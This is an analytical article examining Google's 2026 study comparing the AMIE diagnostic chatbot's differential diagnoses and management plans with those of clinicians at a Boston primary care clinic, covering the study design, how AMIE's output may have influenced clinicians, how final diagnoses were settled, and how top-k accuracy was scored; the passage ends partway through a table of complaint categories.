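# AMIE's diagnoses and management plans compared with those of the treating clinicians in Google's 2026 study of real patients

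## The study and what it compared

In March 2026, researchers from Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, an academic hospital in Boston, released *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026). The study compared diagnoses and care plans for 98 patients from AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a medical chatbot Google built for research, with those of the clinicians who treated them. Physicians rated both sets without knowing the source of either and judged them similar in overall quality. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness or safety of the plans, but the clinicians' plans scored significantly higher on practicality and cost effectiveness.

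Google introduced AMIE in January 2024 as a research system for diagnostic reasoning and conversation. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024), in *AMIE*, suggested that such systems could make care more accessible and consistent. In Google's earlier tests, trained actors played patients in simulated consultations, and AMIE did about as well as primary care physicians or, on some measures, better. Those physicians had to use text chat, which is not how they normally see patients. Actors are also simpler cases than real patients, who may be worried, type slowly or forget when their pain began. In the Boston study, AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models and talked with real patients before their appointments.

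A differential diagnosis is a doctor's list of the conditions a patient may have, with the most likely first. A three-week cough may be the tail end of a cold, or asthma, acid reflux, pneumonia or, rarely, lung cancer. A management plan sets out the tests, treatment and follow-up the clinician proposes. For the cough, it might include a chest X-ray, an inhaler to try for two weeks and a return visit if nothing improves. Two plans can be equally safe but differ a lot in cost. A rating for cost effectiveness is meant to reflect roughly this kind of difference. For example, ordering a CT scan for every cough would miss very little but would be poor value.

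In this study, "urgent care" means an appointment at the patient's ordinary primary care practice, though in the United States the phrase often means a walk-in centre for minor injuries and infections. In the study's registry entry (copied in MedPath's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting*), Beth Israel Deaconess defined it as any type of visit to a primary care provider for a new complaint. The study ran from April to November 2025 at Healthcare Associates, the hospital's primary care clinic, which has about 40,000 patients. Its staff consists of 56 attending physicians (fully trained doctors who carry final responsibility), 110 residents (doctors still in specialist training) and 15 nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who diagnose and treat patients themselves).

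### One patient's path through the study

Suppose the person with the cough books an appointment at Healthcare Associates. A research coordinator, who screens the clinic's schedule every day, sends an information sheet through the online patient portal and then telephones. If the patient agrees and signs a consent form, the two of them fix a time for the chat, which can fall up to five days before the appointment. The patient receives 25 dollars for it. (Recruitment went slowly, and midway through the study the team raised this to 50.)

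For the chat, the patient sits at a computer at home and shares the screen over a video call. The AI supervisor, a board-certified internist from Beth Israel Deaconess, watches with camera and microphone off. AMIE asks about the cough by text, summarises what it has gathered so the patient can correct it, and then lists possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the clinician. Afterwards the supervisor goes over the conversation with the patient and corrects any errors. Supervisors were told to interrupt if they saw a danger to the patient or others, serious distress over the chat or a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end the session. They did not have to stop any of the 100 completed chats for these reasons.

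The patient then saw whichever clinician had the appointment, in person or by telehealth. That clinician was never the supervisor and might not be the patient's regular doctor. Before the visit, the clinician could read AMIE's transcript and summary, which included the list of possible diagnoses. AMIE also wrote a management plan, but only for the research record, and neither the patient nor the clinician saw it.

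The clinician then assesses the patient, decides what is probably causing the cough and writes up the visit in the chart. The clinicians' diagnoses and management plans in the comparison come from these charts. Nobody asked the clinicians to rank possible diagnoses for the study, and a busy doctor who is fairly sure a cough is viral has little reason to write down the other possibilities.

Eight weeks later, a panel of three internists reads the chart, including any laboratory results, scans and specialist notes added since, and settles on a final diagnosis, which serves as the correct answer. The panel also extracts the treating clinician's differential diagnosis and management plan. Three evaluators from a group of eight internal medicine physicians then each score AMIE's differential diagnosis and plan and the clinician's separately, and also compare them side by side.

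Every patient in the study both chatted with AMIE and saw a clinician, so the study compared AMIE's diagnoses and management plan for each patient's complaint with the treating clinician's. There was no comparison group of patients who did not use AMIE.

### Who took part

Participants had to be adults and established patients of the clinic, with a single main complaint, English as their primary language and an account on the patient portal. The clinic's triage staff also had to judge that they did not need emergency care. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer because the supervision ran through screen sharing. The researchers excluded patients with a known pregnancy because of constraints from the hospital's ethics board, and mental health complaints on the grounds that nobody had validated AMIE for psychiatric concerns, even in simulation. Another copy of the registry entry,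 on the website Syfrah, also lists follow-up visits and visits to establish care as exclusions.

These rules exclude some of the hardest work in first-contact medicine. No patient in the study went from triage to emergency care, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to handle such a case with a real patient has not been studied.

During the study period the clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits. The numbers fell from there as follows.

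| Stage | Number | Losses before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care visits on the schedule | 1,452 | Ineligible patients and those who did not join |
| Patients who agreed by phone | 140 | 20 did not finish the consent form; 6 did not turn up for the chat |
| Patients who began the chat | 114 | 7 protocol deviations or technical problems on the patient's side; 5 system failures; 2 patients who turned out to meet an exclusion criterion |
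| Patients who completed the chat | 100 | 2 did not have the scheduled visit |
| Patients in the analysis | 98 | |

Two patients were excluded during the chat because they wanted to discuss something other than the reason for the visit on the clinic's schedule, which is the kind of mismatch that actors leave out. One had a pregnancy-related matter and the other a mental health concern. Two others completed the chat but missed the visit. One had recovered, and the other was outside Massachusetts that day, so state law did not allow the telehealth appointment. Both later saw their primary care provider, and the delay did not harm them.

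By far the largest drop in numbers between clinic visits and the final analysis came before anyone used AMIE. Brodeur and colleagues put enrolment at approximately 10% of urgent care visits, which fits the 140 people who agreed by phone. The 98 people in the analysis come to just under 7%. The participants were people with a suitable computer who were willing to spend time on a chatbot while a doctor watched, not a random sample of the clinic's patients. About a quarter of them had already used a chatbot for their own health.

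They were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. Of the 98, 51% were under 50, 39% were 50 or older, and 10% gave no age range. People over 60 made more than half of all urgent care visits in the period. The computer requirement probably explains part of this difference. Age matters for the comparison because older patients tend to have long medication lists and complicated histories, as the AI supervisors noticed, and a clinician's access to the medical record may well matter most for such patients. The sample was closer to the clinic as a whole in sex and race. Women made up 68% of the sample and 74% of urgent care visits, while White patients made up 49% of the sample and 52% of visits.

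The clinicians compared with AMIE were doctors and nurse practitioners, all of whom Brodeur and colleagues call "PCPs", for primary care providers. Of the 100 patients who completed the chat, 62 had an appointment with an attending, 26 with a resident and 12 with a nurse practitioner. Residents had to settle the final plan under an attending's oversight, while nurse practitioners at this clinic work without it. Only eleven attendings had signed up, with between five and six of the study's patients each on average, so a good part of the human performance comes from a small group of doctors at one clinic.

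### What the study was set up to find out

The team registered the study in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov (NCT06911398), with Beth Israel Deaconess as lead sponsor. The primary outcomes concerned safety and experience: how many chats the supervisors had to stop and why, how well AMIE conducted the conversation, and what patients and clinicians thought of it. The quality of the diagnoses and plans, the basis for comparing AMIE with the clinicians, was a secondary outcome, alongside a set of interviews.

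This was a single-arm feasibility study, in which every participant received the same intervention and the aim was to learn whether it could be carried out. The team began with ten patients and five attendings, paused to review the data, including all the transcripts, and then continued without changing the protocol. Such a design is suited to testing whether patients will finish the chat and whether a supervisor will have to step in, but much less suited to ranking AMIE against clinicians. There was no group of visits in which the clinician worked without AMIE's transcript, so the study cannot show what the same clinicians would have written unaided. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the design "offers challenges to meaningfully evaluate" the secondary outcomes.

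Recruitment was to end at 100 completed chats or 200 consenting patients, whichever came first. The team chose the sample size to suit the clinic's patient volume and to be comparable with the earlier actor studies. Brodeur and colleagues consider it adequate for assessing safety and feasibility, but they do not claim it is adequate for comparing AMIE with the clinicians. "No significant difference" across 98 pairs means that the test did not detect a gap, which is weaker than evidence that no gap exists.

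Alphabet, Google's parent company, or one of its subsidiaries paid for the study. Many of the researchers work for Google and may own Alphabet stock as part of their pay. Adam Rodman, one of the study's leaders and an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study period. The company with the most to gain from a good result therefore helped design the test. That doesn't make the ratings wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at how the team hid the source of each answer from the evaluators.

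### From preprint to *The Lancet*

The preprint appeared on 9 March 2026. Two days later, a post on Google's research blog, *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026), described the work as the first of its kind. *The Lancet* published the peer-reviewed version in October. Google announced it on 8 October in a post titled *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), which doesn't mention the comparison with clinicians in its title.

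Peer review seems to have changed the comparison little. Yesil (2026), in *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, wrote that academic scrutiny had "softened the narrative" and pointed to the physicians' lead on cost effectiveness and practical planning, but both findings were already in the preprint's abstract. In the reviewed version, AMIE's list of diagnoses still included the final one for 90% of patients, a number that Campbell (2026), in *What AI Gets Right In Medicine Is Giving Patients Time To Talk*, turned into the much stronger claim that AMIE got the diagnosis right 90% of the time. Clinicians who had read the transcript still found it helpful for preparing in 33 of 44 cases.

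The two versions differ on how often supervisors corrected or added to a chat. In the preprint, Brodeur and colleagues count three occasions. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE, which had placed a past operation in the future. In the *Lancet* version, supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* breaks these down into one hallucination (a false statement that the chatbot made up) and five conversations in which a supervisor supplied missing clinical information. Neither count affects the evaluators' ratings, and both versions report no safety stops.

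The *Lancet* version is also more direct about use without a doctor. In the preprint, the researchers raised the possibility of AI agents assessing patients and making decisions autonomously in certain clinical scenarios, subject to further studies. Hits Radio quotes them as writing in *The Lancet* that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

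## What AMIE and the treating clinicians each had to work from

AMIE based its answers on one typed conversation with the patient. The clinician had an appointment with the patient, the medical record and, in many cases, AMIE's own list of possible diagnoses. The evaluators therefore compared answers that were based on unequal information and were not independent of each other.

### How AMIE reached its answer

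AMIE ran on a general-purpose Gemini model that Google had not trained further for medicine. Prompts adapted from an earlier version of AMIE told the model how to take a history and when to move on. The team refined these prompts using feedback from clinical experts and practice conversations in which another AI played the patient.

Throughout the chat, AMIE kept a running internal record with a summary of the patient's story, a working differential diagnosis, the important gaps in what it knew and a draft management plan. It used this record to choose its questions. If reflux and asthma were both on the list for a cough and the patient had not mentioned heartburn, for instance, that was a gap to ask about. Brodeur and colleagues divide the conversation into five phases, each with its own prompts:

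1. Intake: AMIE greets the patient and asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. History taking: it asks about symptoms and relevant history, generating each question from its current hypotheses and gaps instead of following a script.
3. Diagnostic validation: it looks for details that would separate the likely diagnoses from one another, then summarises the story and invites corrections.
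4. Delivery of the assessment: it presents possible diagnoses and next steps, worded as matters to discuss with the clinician.
5. Wrap-up: it answers further questions, sometimes revising its assessment, until the patient ends the chat.

AMIE's side of the comparison consists of its differential diagnosis and the management plan that the system stored for research after the chat.

AMIE based its diagnoses and management plans on what the patient had typed. It could not look up earlier test results, check a medication list, listen to a chest, press on an abdomen or hear the patient's voice. Google had tested earlier versions on images and other clinical material, but in Boston AMIE worked only with text.

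Within those limits, AMIE seems to have asked good questions. Based on the median of three evaluators' scores, it received the top mark for drawing out the main complaint in 97 of the 98 chats, for past medical history in 83 and for medication history in 81. Family history was the weakest area, with unfavourable marks in four chats, though in 43 others the evaluators considered it acceptable to leave the subject out. The evaluators were rating AMIE's questions, however, and even a patient who is asked good questions may forget to mention a blood thinner that a clinician could find in the medical record.

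The conditions also helped AMIE in some ways. The chat did not have to fit into an appointment slot, which matters for patients who type slowly or have a long medical history. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching. Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had read online, which can mislead a language model.

### The change of model after 50 chats

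After 50 completed chats, AMIE had become slow because the research infrastructure was short of computing power. The team switched its base model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is lighter and faster. Brodeur and colleagues write that they expected only minimal loss of performance.

The paper does not report results separately for the two models, so readers cannot check whether Flash was weaker than Pro, as would be expected. Every overall figure for AMIE averages results from both models, each of which handled about half the patients. If Flash was weaker, the average understates AMIE's performance with Pro and overstates its performance with Flash.

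Splitting the results by model would have needed no new data and could have revealed a large difference, though a comparison of two groups of about 50 patients can easily miss a modest one. A team repeating the study should use one model throughout or at least publish the ratings for each.

### What the clinicians had

| | AMIE | Treating clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's account | Typed chat, up to five days before the visit | Conversation at the visit, in person or by telehealth |
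| Physical examination | None | Yes, though limited by telehealth |
| Health record | None | Yes |
| Voice and appearance | None | Yes |
| Access to the other side's answer | None | Transcript and summary, including possible diagnoses but not the stored plan |
| Source of the answer that evaluators rated | System log | Chart notes |

The clinician also had more recent information. In five days a cough can clear up or a fever can develop, and AMIE could not reassess the patient. The patient could tell the clinician about any correction the AI supervisor made after the chat, but the correction came too late to affect AMIE's questions.

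Clinicians received AMIE's transcript and summary by email because the study's software was not connected to the clinic's record system. Research staff first had to store the files securely, which took time, and some clinicians received them outside their usual preparation hours. For visits with residents, only the resident received the transcript, because the team could not predict which of several attendings the resident would discuss the patient with. The attending who oversaw the resident's final plan might therefore know AMIE's suggestions only second-hand.

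The ten clinicians who saw the most patients in the study gave interviews afterwards. They compared AMIE's write-ups to those of a third-year medical student and said the summary was often more detailed than a standard intake note. Because the history was already written, they spent more of the visit checking information and less collecting it. This is a sensible use of the chatbot, but it means the clinicians based their diagnoses and plans partly on history that AMIE had collected.

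### Taking the clinicians' answers from the charts

AMIE's answers were ready-made for the comparison, while the three internists who settled the final diagnosis had to reconstruct the clinicians' answers from the charts. A doctor may think of pneumonia and dismiss it after hearing clear lungs, and if the note does not mention pneumonia, the extracted differential will not either. AMIE, by contrast, had instructions to produce a list, and its lists tended to be longer. (The team later cut both lists to the same length before the evaluators saw them.)

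Extracting the clinicians' answers from their notes also requires judgement, because a note might mention reflux without making clear whether the clinician still considered it possible. The internists could read the eight weeks of records that followed, and someone who knows that the patient turned out to have reflux may be more likely to count it as part of the original differential. Brodeur and colleagues hid AMIE's output from the panel while it settled the final diagnosis, but they do not describe using separate groups to extract the clinicians' answers and to settle the outcome, which would have removed this risk.

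The clinicians' diagnoses could also have come from the survey they received after the visit, which began by asking for their working differential as a numbered list of any length. Brodeur and colleagues report the survey's results on helpfulness, harm, trust and changes in behaviour, but not these lists, and they say the clinicians' answers in the comparison came from the charts.

The study may have used charts instead of the clinicians' survey lists because clinicians returned only 60 surveys for the 98 visits, whereas every visit had a chart. The lists could still have served as a check on what the panel extracted from the charts. If clinicians typically named four conditions in the survey and the panel found two in the chart, the extraction would be missing about half of what the clinicians had considered. The lists would not have ensured independence from AMIE, though, because clinicians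 wrote them after the visit, when many had already read its output.

### How many clinicians had seen AMIE's suggestions

In 16 of the 60 surveys, clinicians reported that they had no chance to read AMIE's output before the appointment. In the other 44, they had read it. When asked whether the chat may have changed what they did in the consultation, these clinicians answered "definitely yes" in 9 surveys and "probably yes" in 16.

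| Clinician's report | Visits |
|---|---|
| Had read the output; it definitely or probably changed their actions | 25 |
| Had read it; undecided or no answer on this question | 11 |
| Had read it; it probably or definitely did not change their actions | 8 |
| Had not had a chance to read it | 16 |
| No survey returned | 38 |
| Total | 98 |

Clinicians therefore read AMIE's output in time for at least 44 of the 98 visits. The total could be as high as 82 if everyone who skipped the survey also read it, or about 72 if they read it as often as those who responded.

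The 25 positive answers may include cases where the diagnosis did not change, because the question was about behaviour in general. A clinician who skipped a few routine questions because the transcript had covered them could fairly answer yes. Clinicians may also be influenced without reporting it, because they don't notice it. A doctor who reads "acid reflux" before meeting the patient may think of it early and never know whether they would have done so anyway. Psychologists call the influence of an early suggestion anchoring, and the AI supervisors warned about it in their interviews.

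Even the 16 clinicians who had not read AMIE's output were not fully shielded from it, because their patients had seen AMIE's list and had been encouraged to discuss it at the visit. A patient who said "the chatbot thought it could be reflux," for example, would have passed on part of AMIE's answer. Clinicians also said in the interviews that patients arrived with their thoughts in order and a clearer story to tell.

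Copies of the study's registration on MedPath and Tundra Space, the latter last updated in April 2026, say that the AI's diagnostic and management plans "will not be shared with the patient or physician". In the actual study, however, AMIE showed patients the possible diagnoses, and clinicians received them in the transcript.

Some management advice may have reached clinicians the same way. Brodeur and colleagues write in one passage that patients and clinicians saw only the list of potential diagnoses, but elsewhere they describe AMIE offering next steps when a patient asked for them. Hits Radio, reporting on the *Lancet* version, also mentions next steps "in some cases". The transcript included everything AMIE wrote in the chat, so a clinician could have read a suggestion for a chest X-ray without seeing the stored plan. The preprint does not report how many chats included such suggestions.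 They were probably less common than shared diagnoses, because AMIE had instructions to leave treatment decisions to the clinician, and more than a fifth of patients chose "cannot rate" or "does not apply" when asked about its treatment plan.

### What this does to the comparison

Brodeur and colleagues present the design as an attempt at a fair comparison. Unlike in Google's earlier studies, each side worked in what the researchers call "its most natural form", with AMIE chatting by text and the clinicians seeing patients live. They acknowledge that the method favoured the physicians, who had more context, including AMIE's transcript and summary. They also suggest that AMIE's lack of context justified its broader list of diagnoses and probably contributed to its lower scores for practicality and cost effectiveness.

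The clinicians had more information than AMIE. A clinician can sometimes rule out pneumonia with a stethoscope, for example, and so needs fewer tests than a chatbot does. The paper attributes AMIE's lower scores to this difference, but that remains a hypothesis because the study never gave AMIE the health record or the examination findings to see whether its plans improved. The clinicians were also working in an unfamiliar way, with a chatbot's interview to read before the visit, and they had varying amounts of help from AMIE.

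That help can improve the clinician's answer and therefore its rating. Suppose a doctor would have attributed a cough to a cold, but AMIE's list includes reflux. The doctor asks about heartburn, the patient says yes, and the chart now names the right condition. Matching that answer is more impressive than matching what the doctor would have written unaided. But AMIE's list did not include the final diagnosis for about one patient in ten, and for those patients it could have drawn the clinician towards the wrong conditions.

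Seeing AMIE's list can also make the clinicians' answers more like AMIE's. If every clinician copied the list, the evaluators would find no difference in any case, whether the list was excellent or terrible. They could not tell from this how clinicians compare with AMIE when they work alone.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose evaluators compared AMIE's differentials with those of unaided clinicians, and preferred AMIE's for 30 patients, preferred the clinician's for 10 and rated the other 58 equal. If the two sides were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about twice in a thousand tries, so this would count as a clear win for AMIE. If the clinicians instead read AMIE's list and adopted its better answer for 15 of those 30 patients, the split would become 15 to 10. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 42% of the time,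 so the study would report no significant difference, even though AMIE was clearly ahead of unaided clinicians.

The example also works in reverse if clinicians give up better answers of their own for AMIE's. Nobody can tell from the published ratings how often either happened. For this reason, "the method favoured the physicians" is an incomplete description of the problem. Extra information from the examination and the record does favour them, but reading AMIE's list can hide a real gap in either direction. (It may also have shaped the final diagnosis, which for some patients was simply the clinician's own judgement.)

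### How to keep the two answers apart

The team had reasons to send the transcript. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes the goal of the Boston study as demonstrating the system's safety, and the researchers also wanted to know whether clinicians found the output useful, which required showing it to them. But a study can measure usefulness and still get an independent opinion if it asks clinicians for their views both before and after they see the output.

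The clinician would first see the patient with the usual access to the health record. Before opening the transcript, the clinician would enter a ranked differential and a management plan in a short form, which the software would then lock. The clinician would then read AMIE's output and revise the answers if that seemed worthwhile. Evaluators could compare AMIE's answers with the clinician's locked ones, and the difference between the clinician's locked and revised answers would show what AMIE's output had added. The form would also replace the extraction from charts, at least for this purpose.

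For this to work, the patient must not see AMIE's list of diagnoses until the clinician has locked in a first answer. AMIE could take the history as before and withhold the list until then. The patient would still have rehearsed the story, which may help the clinician a little, but would have no suggested diagnosis to pass on. This would add a few minutes in a busy clinic, and clinicians could no longer use the transcript to prepare for the visit, which many of the Boston clinicians valued.

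Instead of asking each clinician twice, a team could randomise visits so that only some clinicians receive AMIE's output beforehand. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* shows that this is practical at scale, describing a trial in China that randomised 2,138 participants at two centres. A chatbot called PreA interviewed patients and gave specialists a report with suggested diagnoses and tests, while the control reports contained only age and sex. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients used PreA without staff assistance and 4.41 minutes without PreA. These measured times are firmer evidence that such a system changes a visit than a clinician's recollection, though part of the difference may be due to patients having already rehearsed their story to the chatbot.

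Neither arrangement gives the two sides equal information, and whether that matters depends on the study's purpose. A clinic deciding how to use AMIE may well want to compare the chatbot as it would operate in practice with a clinician who can examine patients, but a researcher studying the quality of the reasoning needs both sides to work from the same material. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* came closer to this by using completed files from real patients, including heart scans and electrocardiograms. General cardiologists assessed the cases with or without AMIE's help, as decided at random, and specialists rated the assessments without knowing which ones AMIE had helped with.

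The Boston transcripts would allow a cheaper comparison, since no new patients would need to be recruited. Physicians who had never met the patients could read each chat, with AMIE's assessment removed, and write their own differential diagnosis and management plan. They would have the same text as AMIE but could not ask their own questions.

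## Finding the final diagnosis and checking AMIE's list against it

In the Boston study, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, which is the study's best-known result. Physicians on the study team supplied each patient's final diagnosis and the rule for deciding whether something on AMIE's list matched it. They scored only AMIE's lists this way, so there is no comparable figure for the clinicians.

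### Settling the final diagnosis

Three internists from Beth Israel Deaconess, Adam Rodman, Jacob Koshy and Peter Brodeur, read the charts after eight weeks. For each patient, they chose what Brodeur and colleagues call the most reasonable final diagnosis. The chart of the patient with the cough might contain a breathing test from the third week that showed asthma, or it might contain nothing after the first visit because the cough went away.

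"Most reasonable" fairly describes the kind of diagnosis a chart can support, but the evidence for such a diagnosis can be strong or weak. Brodeur and colleagues do not report how often the three reviewers disagreed or how they resolved disagreements. They also do not list the final diagnoses, so a reader cannot tell how many were specific diseases and how many were closer to restated symptoms, such as "back strain". Restated symptoms are easier to match.

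Eight weeks is also longer than the four the team had planned, according to the copies of the registration on MedPath and Syfrah. The extra time probably made the final diagnoses more accurate, since a specialist appointment can easily take more than a month to arrange. But it changed how the study defined a correct diagnosis, and the preprint doesn't explain the change. Eight weeks is still too short to diagnose some slow diseases, and the chart may not include care that a patient received elsewhere.

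The team hid AMIE's output from the panel, but one panel member, Rodman, was probably not fully blinded. Before the chat transcripts went to Google, Rodman checked them for names and other identifying details, and the transcripts contained AMIE's possible diagnoses. It is unclear whether Rodman did this before or after the panel's review, and someone who searches 100 transcripts for names and dates may remember little about the diagnoses. Still, a team repeating the study could easily give the privacy check to someone outside the panel.

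### Scoring a list

Rodman and Koshy then compared AMIE's lists with the final diagnoses, consulting the chat transcripts as needed. Each separately scored every list on the five-point Bond/Graber scale, and they discussed any differing scores until they agreed. The scale is older than today's chatbots. In *Differential Diagnosis Generators*, Bond, Schwartz and Weaver (2012) evaluated earlier computer programs that suggest diagnoses from a patient's symptoms.

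The table gives the five points and AMIE's results. The examples are invented and assume a final diagnosis of cough-variant asthma, a form of asthma whose only symptom is a cough.

| Score | What the list contains | Example of the closest entry | AMIE's lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The actual diagnosis | Cough-variant asthma | 80 |
| 4 | Something very close, but not exact | Asthma | 8 |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped | Airways left oversensitive by a cold | 8 |
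| 2 | Something related, but unlikely to help | Pneumonia | 1 |
| 1 | Nothing close | Side effect of a blood pressure drug | 1 |

Suppose AMIE's list for this patient was a lingering cough after a cold, then asthma, acid reflux and postnasal drip. Asthma is the closest entry to the final diagnosis of cough-variant asthma, so the list scores 4. For every 4 or 5, Rodman and Koshy also recorded the position of the matching entry, which here is second. A more generous rater might give this list a 5 because cough-variant asthma is a type of asthma, but AMIE's accuracy would not change, since the study counts both 4 and 5 as hits.

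Brodeur and colleagues do not explain why a 4 counts as a hit, but the choice makes sense because doctors and chatbots often name the same illness in more or less detail, and a rule that accepted only exact matches would partly measure wording. A doctor who reads "asthma" will probably order the same breathing test as one who reads "cough-variant asthma".

AMIE's list contained the exact diagnosis for 80 of the 98 patients (82%), and counting the eight near matches, which scored 4, as correct raises its accuracy to 90%. Of the ten misses, eight scored 3, just below the cut-off, and two scored lower, so most were fairly close. Accuracy would have been 82% if the raters had scored every 4 as a 3, and 98% if they had scored every 3 as a 4.

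A rater's hopes can influence whether a list gets a 3 or a 4. Rodman and Koshy both co-wrote the study and knew that they were scoring AMIE, and Rodman was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study period. This does not show that they were generous, but the preprint does not report how often they agreed before discussing a case, which would at least have shown how hard the decisions were. Two outside physicians could score the 98 lists in a few days, and if they found a similar number of hits, this concern would largely disappear.

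### AMIE's accuracy at different list lengths

Top-k accuracy is the share of patients whose final diagnosis matches one of the first *k* entries on the list. For example, top-3 accuracy counts a match with any of the first three.

| Entries counted | Patients with a match | Added by the last entry | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 55 | 55 | 56% | 46–66% |
| First 2 | 68 | 13 | 69% | 60–79% |
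| First 3 | 73 | 5 | 74% | 66–83% |
| First 4 | 78 | 5 | 80% | 72–88% |
| First 5 | 83 | 5 | 85% | 78–92% |
| First 6 | 85 | 2 | 87% | 80–93% |
| First 7 | 88 | 3 | 90% | 84–96% |

Entries eight to ten added no further matches. The top-3 figure is 74.5%, which appears as 75% in the preprint's abstract.

Brodeur and colleagues draw the 95% intervals as error bars without printing the numbers. The intervals in the table come from the standard formula for a proportion *p* among *n* patients:

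p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the first entry, *p* is 55/98, or 0.561, and the formula gives a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. The formula becomes less reliable as a proportion approaches 100%. For the top-7 figure, Wilson's method, a common alternative, gives 82–94% instead of 84–96%. Both methods account only for chance in which 98 patients were included, not for errors in the final diagnoses or generous scoring.

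A longer list can raise the score on this measure but never lower it, because each added entry is another chance to match the final diagnosis and wrong entries aren't penalized. A program that listed every known disease would score 100% if the raters counted the whole list, but it would be useless. AMIE's accuracy rises from 56% when only its first entry is counted to 90% when its first seven are, although the list itself is the same.

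In practice, wrong entries can do harm. A patient who reads seven possible explanations for a cough may worry about the worst one, and a doctor may order a scan to rule it out. But an unlikely diagnosis in sixth place, such as a blood clot in the lung, may still be the most important one on the list. Top-k accuracy doesn't account for how dangerous it would be to miss a diagnosis.

For most readers, the top-1 and top-3 figures are probably more informative than the 90%. People usually take "got the diagnosis right" to mean that the doctor's leading diagnosis was correct, and by that standard AMIE was right for 56% of patients. That isn't necessarily a poor result for a system that could not examine patients or order tests, since patients with different conditions can describe the same symptoms.

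### Why there is no such figure for the clinicians

The preprint doesn't report top-k accuracy for the treating clinicians, so readers can't tell from these numbers whether AMIE's diagnoses matched the final one more or less often than the clinicians' did.

The panel had already extracted the clinicians' differentials from the charts, so scoring them on the same scale would have required no new data. But the result would have been hard to interpret, because for 35 of the 98 patients the final diagnosis was the clinician's own presumptive diagnosis, made without further testing. The clinicians would score close to 100% on those patients almost by definition.

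For the other 63 patients, a test or a specialist had contributed to the final diagnosis, so checking both AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses against it would be meaningful. The fairest comparison would use only the first diagnosis on each list, because AMIE's lists tended to be longer, and the raters would not know which side had written it. Without that check, the comparison between the two sides depends on the evaluators' ratings, which measure how good physicians judge a list to be.

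### How the final diagnoses were confirmed

After the study, Rodman went through the charts again and labelled how each final diagnosis came about. A test had confirmed the diagnosis for 46 patients, and a specialist had been involved for 31. Some patients belong to both groups. The published totals imply this breakdown:

| Basis of the final diagnosis | Patients |
|---|---|
| The clinician's presumptive diagnosis, with no test or specialist | 35 |
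| A specialist, without a confirming test | 17 |
| A test, without a specialist | 32 |
| Both a test and a specialist | 14 |
| Total | 98 |

The 35 presumptive diagnoses are the weakest part of the reference answer. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that many urgent care complaints clear up by themselves, so nobody has a reason to investigate them. For example, if a clinician attributes a cough to a cold and the cough stops, the diagnosis in the chart will be a cold. If the cause was actually mild asthma set off by a passing allergy, AMIE would lose a point for correctly listing asthma first.

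Errors could also favour AMIE, because many clinicians had read its list. Suppose AMIE suggests reflux, and the clinician reads this before the visit, finds it plausible and writes "reflux" in the chart. The cough goes away. Eight weeks later the panel finds nothing to contradict the chart and adopts reflux as the final diagnosis, so AMIE's list scores a 5. Blinding the panel cannot prevent this, because AMIE has already influenced the clinician's note, and through it the diagnosis used to score AMIE's list.

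Nobody has published how many of the 35 presumptive diagnoses came from clinicians who had read AMIE's output. Clinicians reported reading it in time for 44 of the 98 visits, so if the visits behind those 35 diagnoses were typical of the whole study, the number would be at least 16. Reading the output would not necessarily have changed the diagnosis.

One check is to look only at patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, because a positive throat swab does not depend on what the clinician had read. Brodeur and colleagues compared those 46 patients with the other 52. AMIE's accuracy was high in both groups and somewhat higher in the group without a test, but the difference was not significant. They had expected that a gap might appear because a diagnosis that takes several investigations to establish relies on information AMIE never had. A lower score in the tested group could therefore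 reflect harder cases, AMIE's influence on the diagnoses in the untested group, or both.

With groups this small, a fairly large difference in accuracy can go undetected. If seven of AMIE's ten misses were in the tested group and three in the other, its accuracy would be 85% in the first and 94% in the second. But even if AMIE were equally accurate in both groups, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time, so the difference would not count as statistically significant.

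The totals still set a minimum for AMIE's accuracy in the tested group. AMIE's lists missed the final diagnosis for only ten patients, so even if all ten were in the tested group, the lists would have included it for 36 of those 46 patients, or 78%. AMIE's influence on the clinicians therefore cannot account for most of its success, at least when all seven entries count. The totals set no useful minimum for the first entry alone, because it missed the final diagnosis for 43 patients, and nearly all of them could have been in the tested group.

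Tests are also an imperfect reference because clinicians order them for conditions they already suspect. If a clinician and AMIE both overlook a thyroid problem, nobody orders the blood test that would reveal it, and the mistake never shows up in the chart. Some of AMIE's hits may therefore be errors it shared with the clinician. A future study could reduce this problem by calling every patient after two or three months to ask whether the complaint has returned or another doctor has found a different cause. It could also give everyone with the same complaint a fixed set of tests, though this would cost more.

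### The mix of complaints

AMIE's accuracy also depends on what was wrong with the patients. Brodeur and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the study's diagnoses, and those from all new urgent care visits in the same period, into categories from a family medicine teaching guide. These are the largest categories and the ones that differed most:

| Category | Study patients | Share of study | Share of clinic's urgent care visits |
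|---|---|---|---|
| Upper respiratory, head, eyes, ears, nose and throat | 14 | 14.3% | 18.3% |
| Skin lesions, rashes and bites | 13 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
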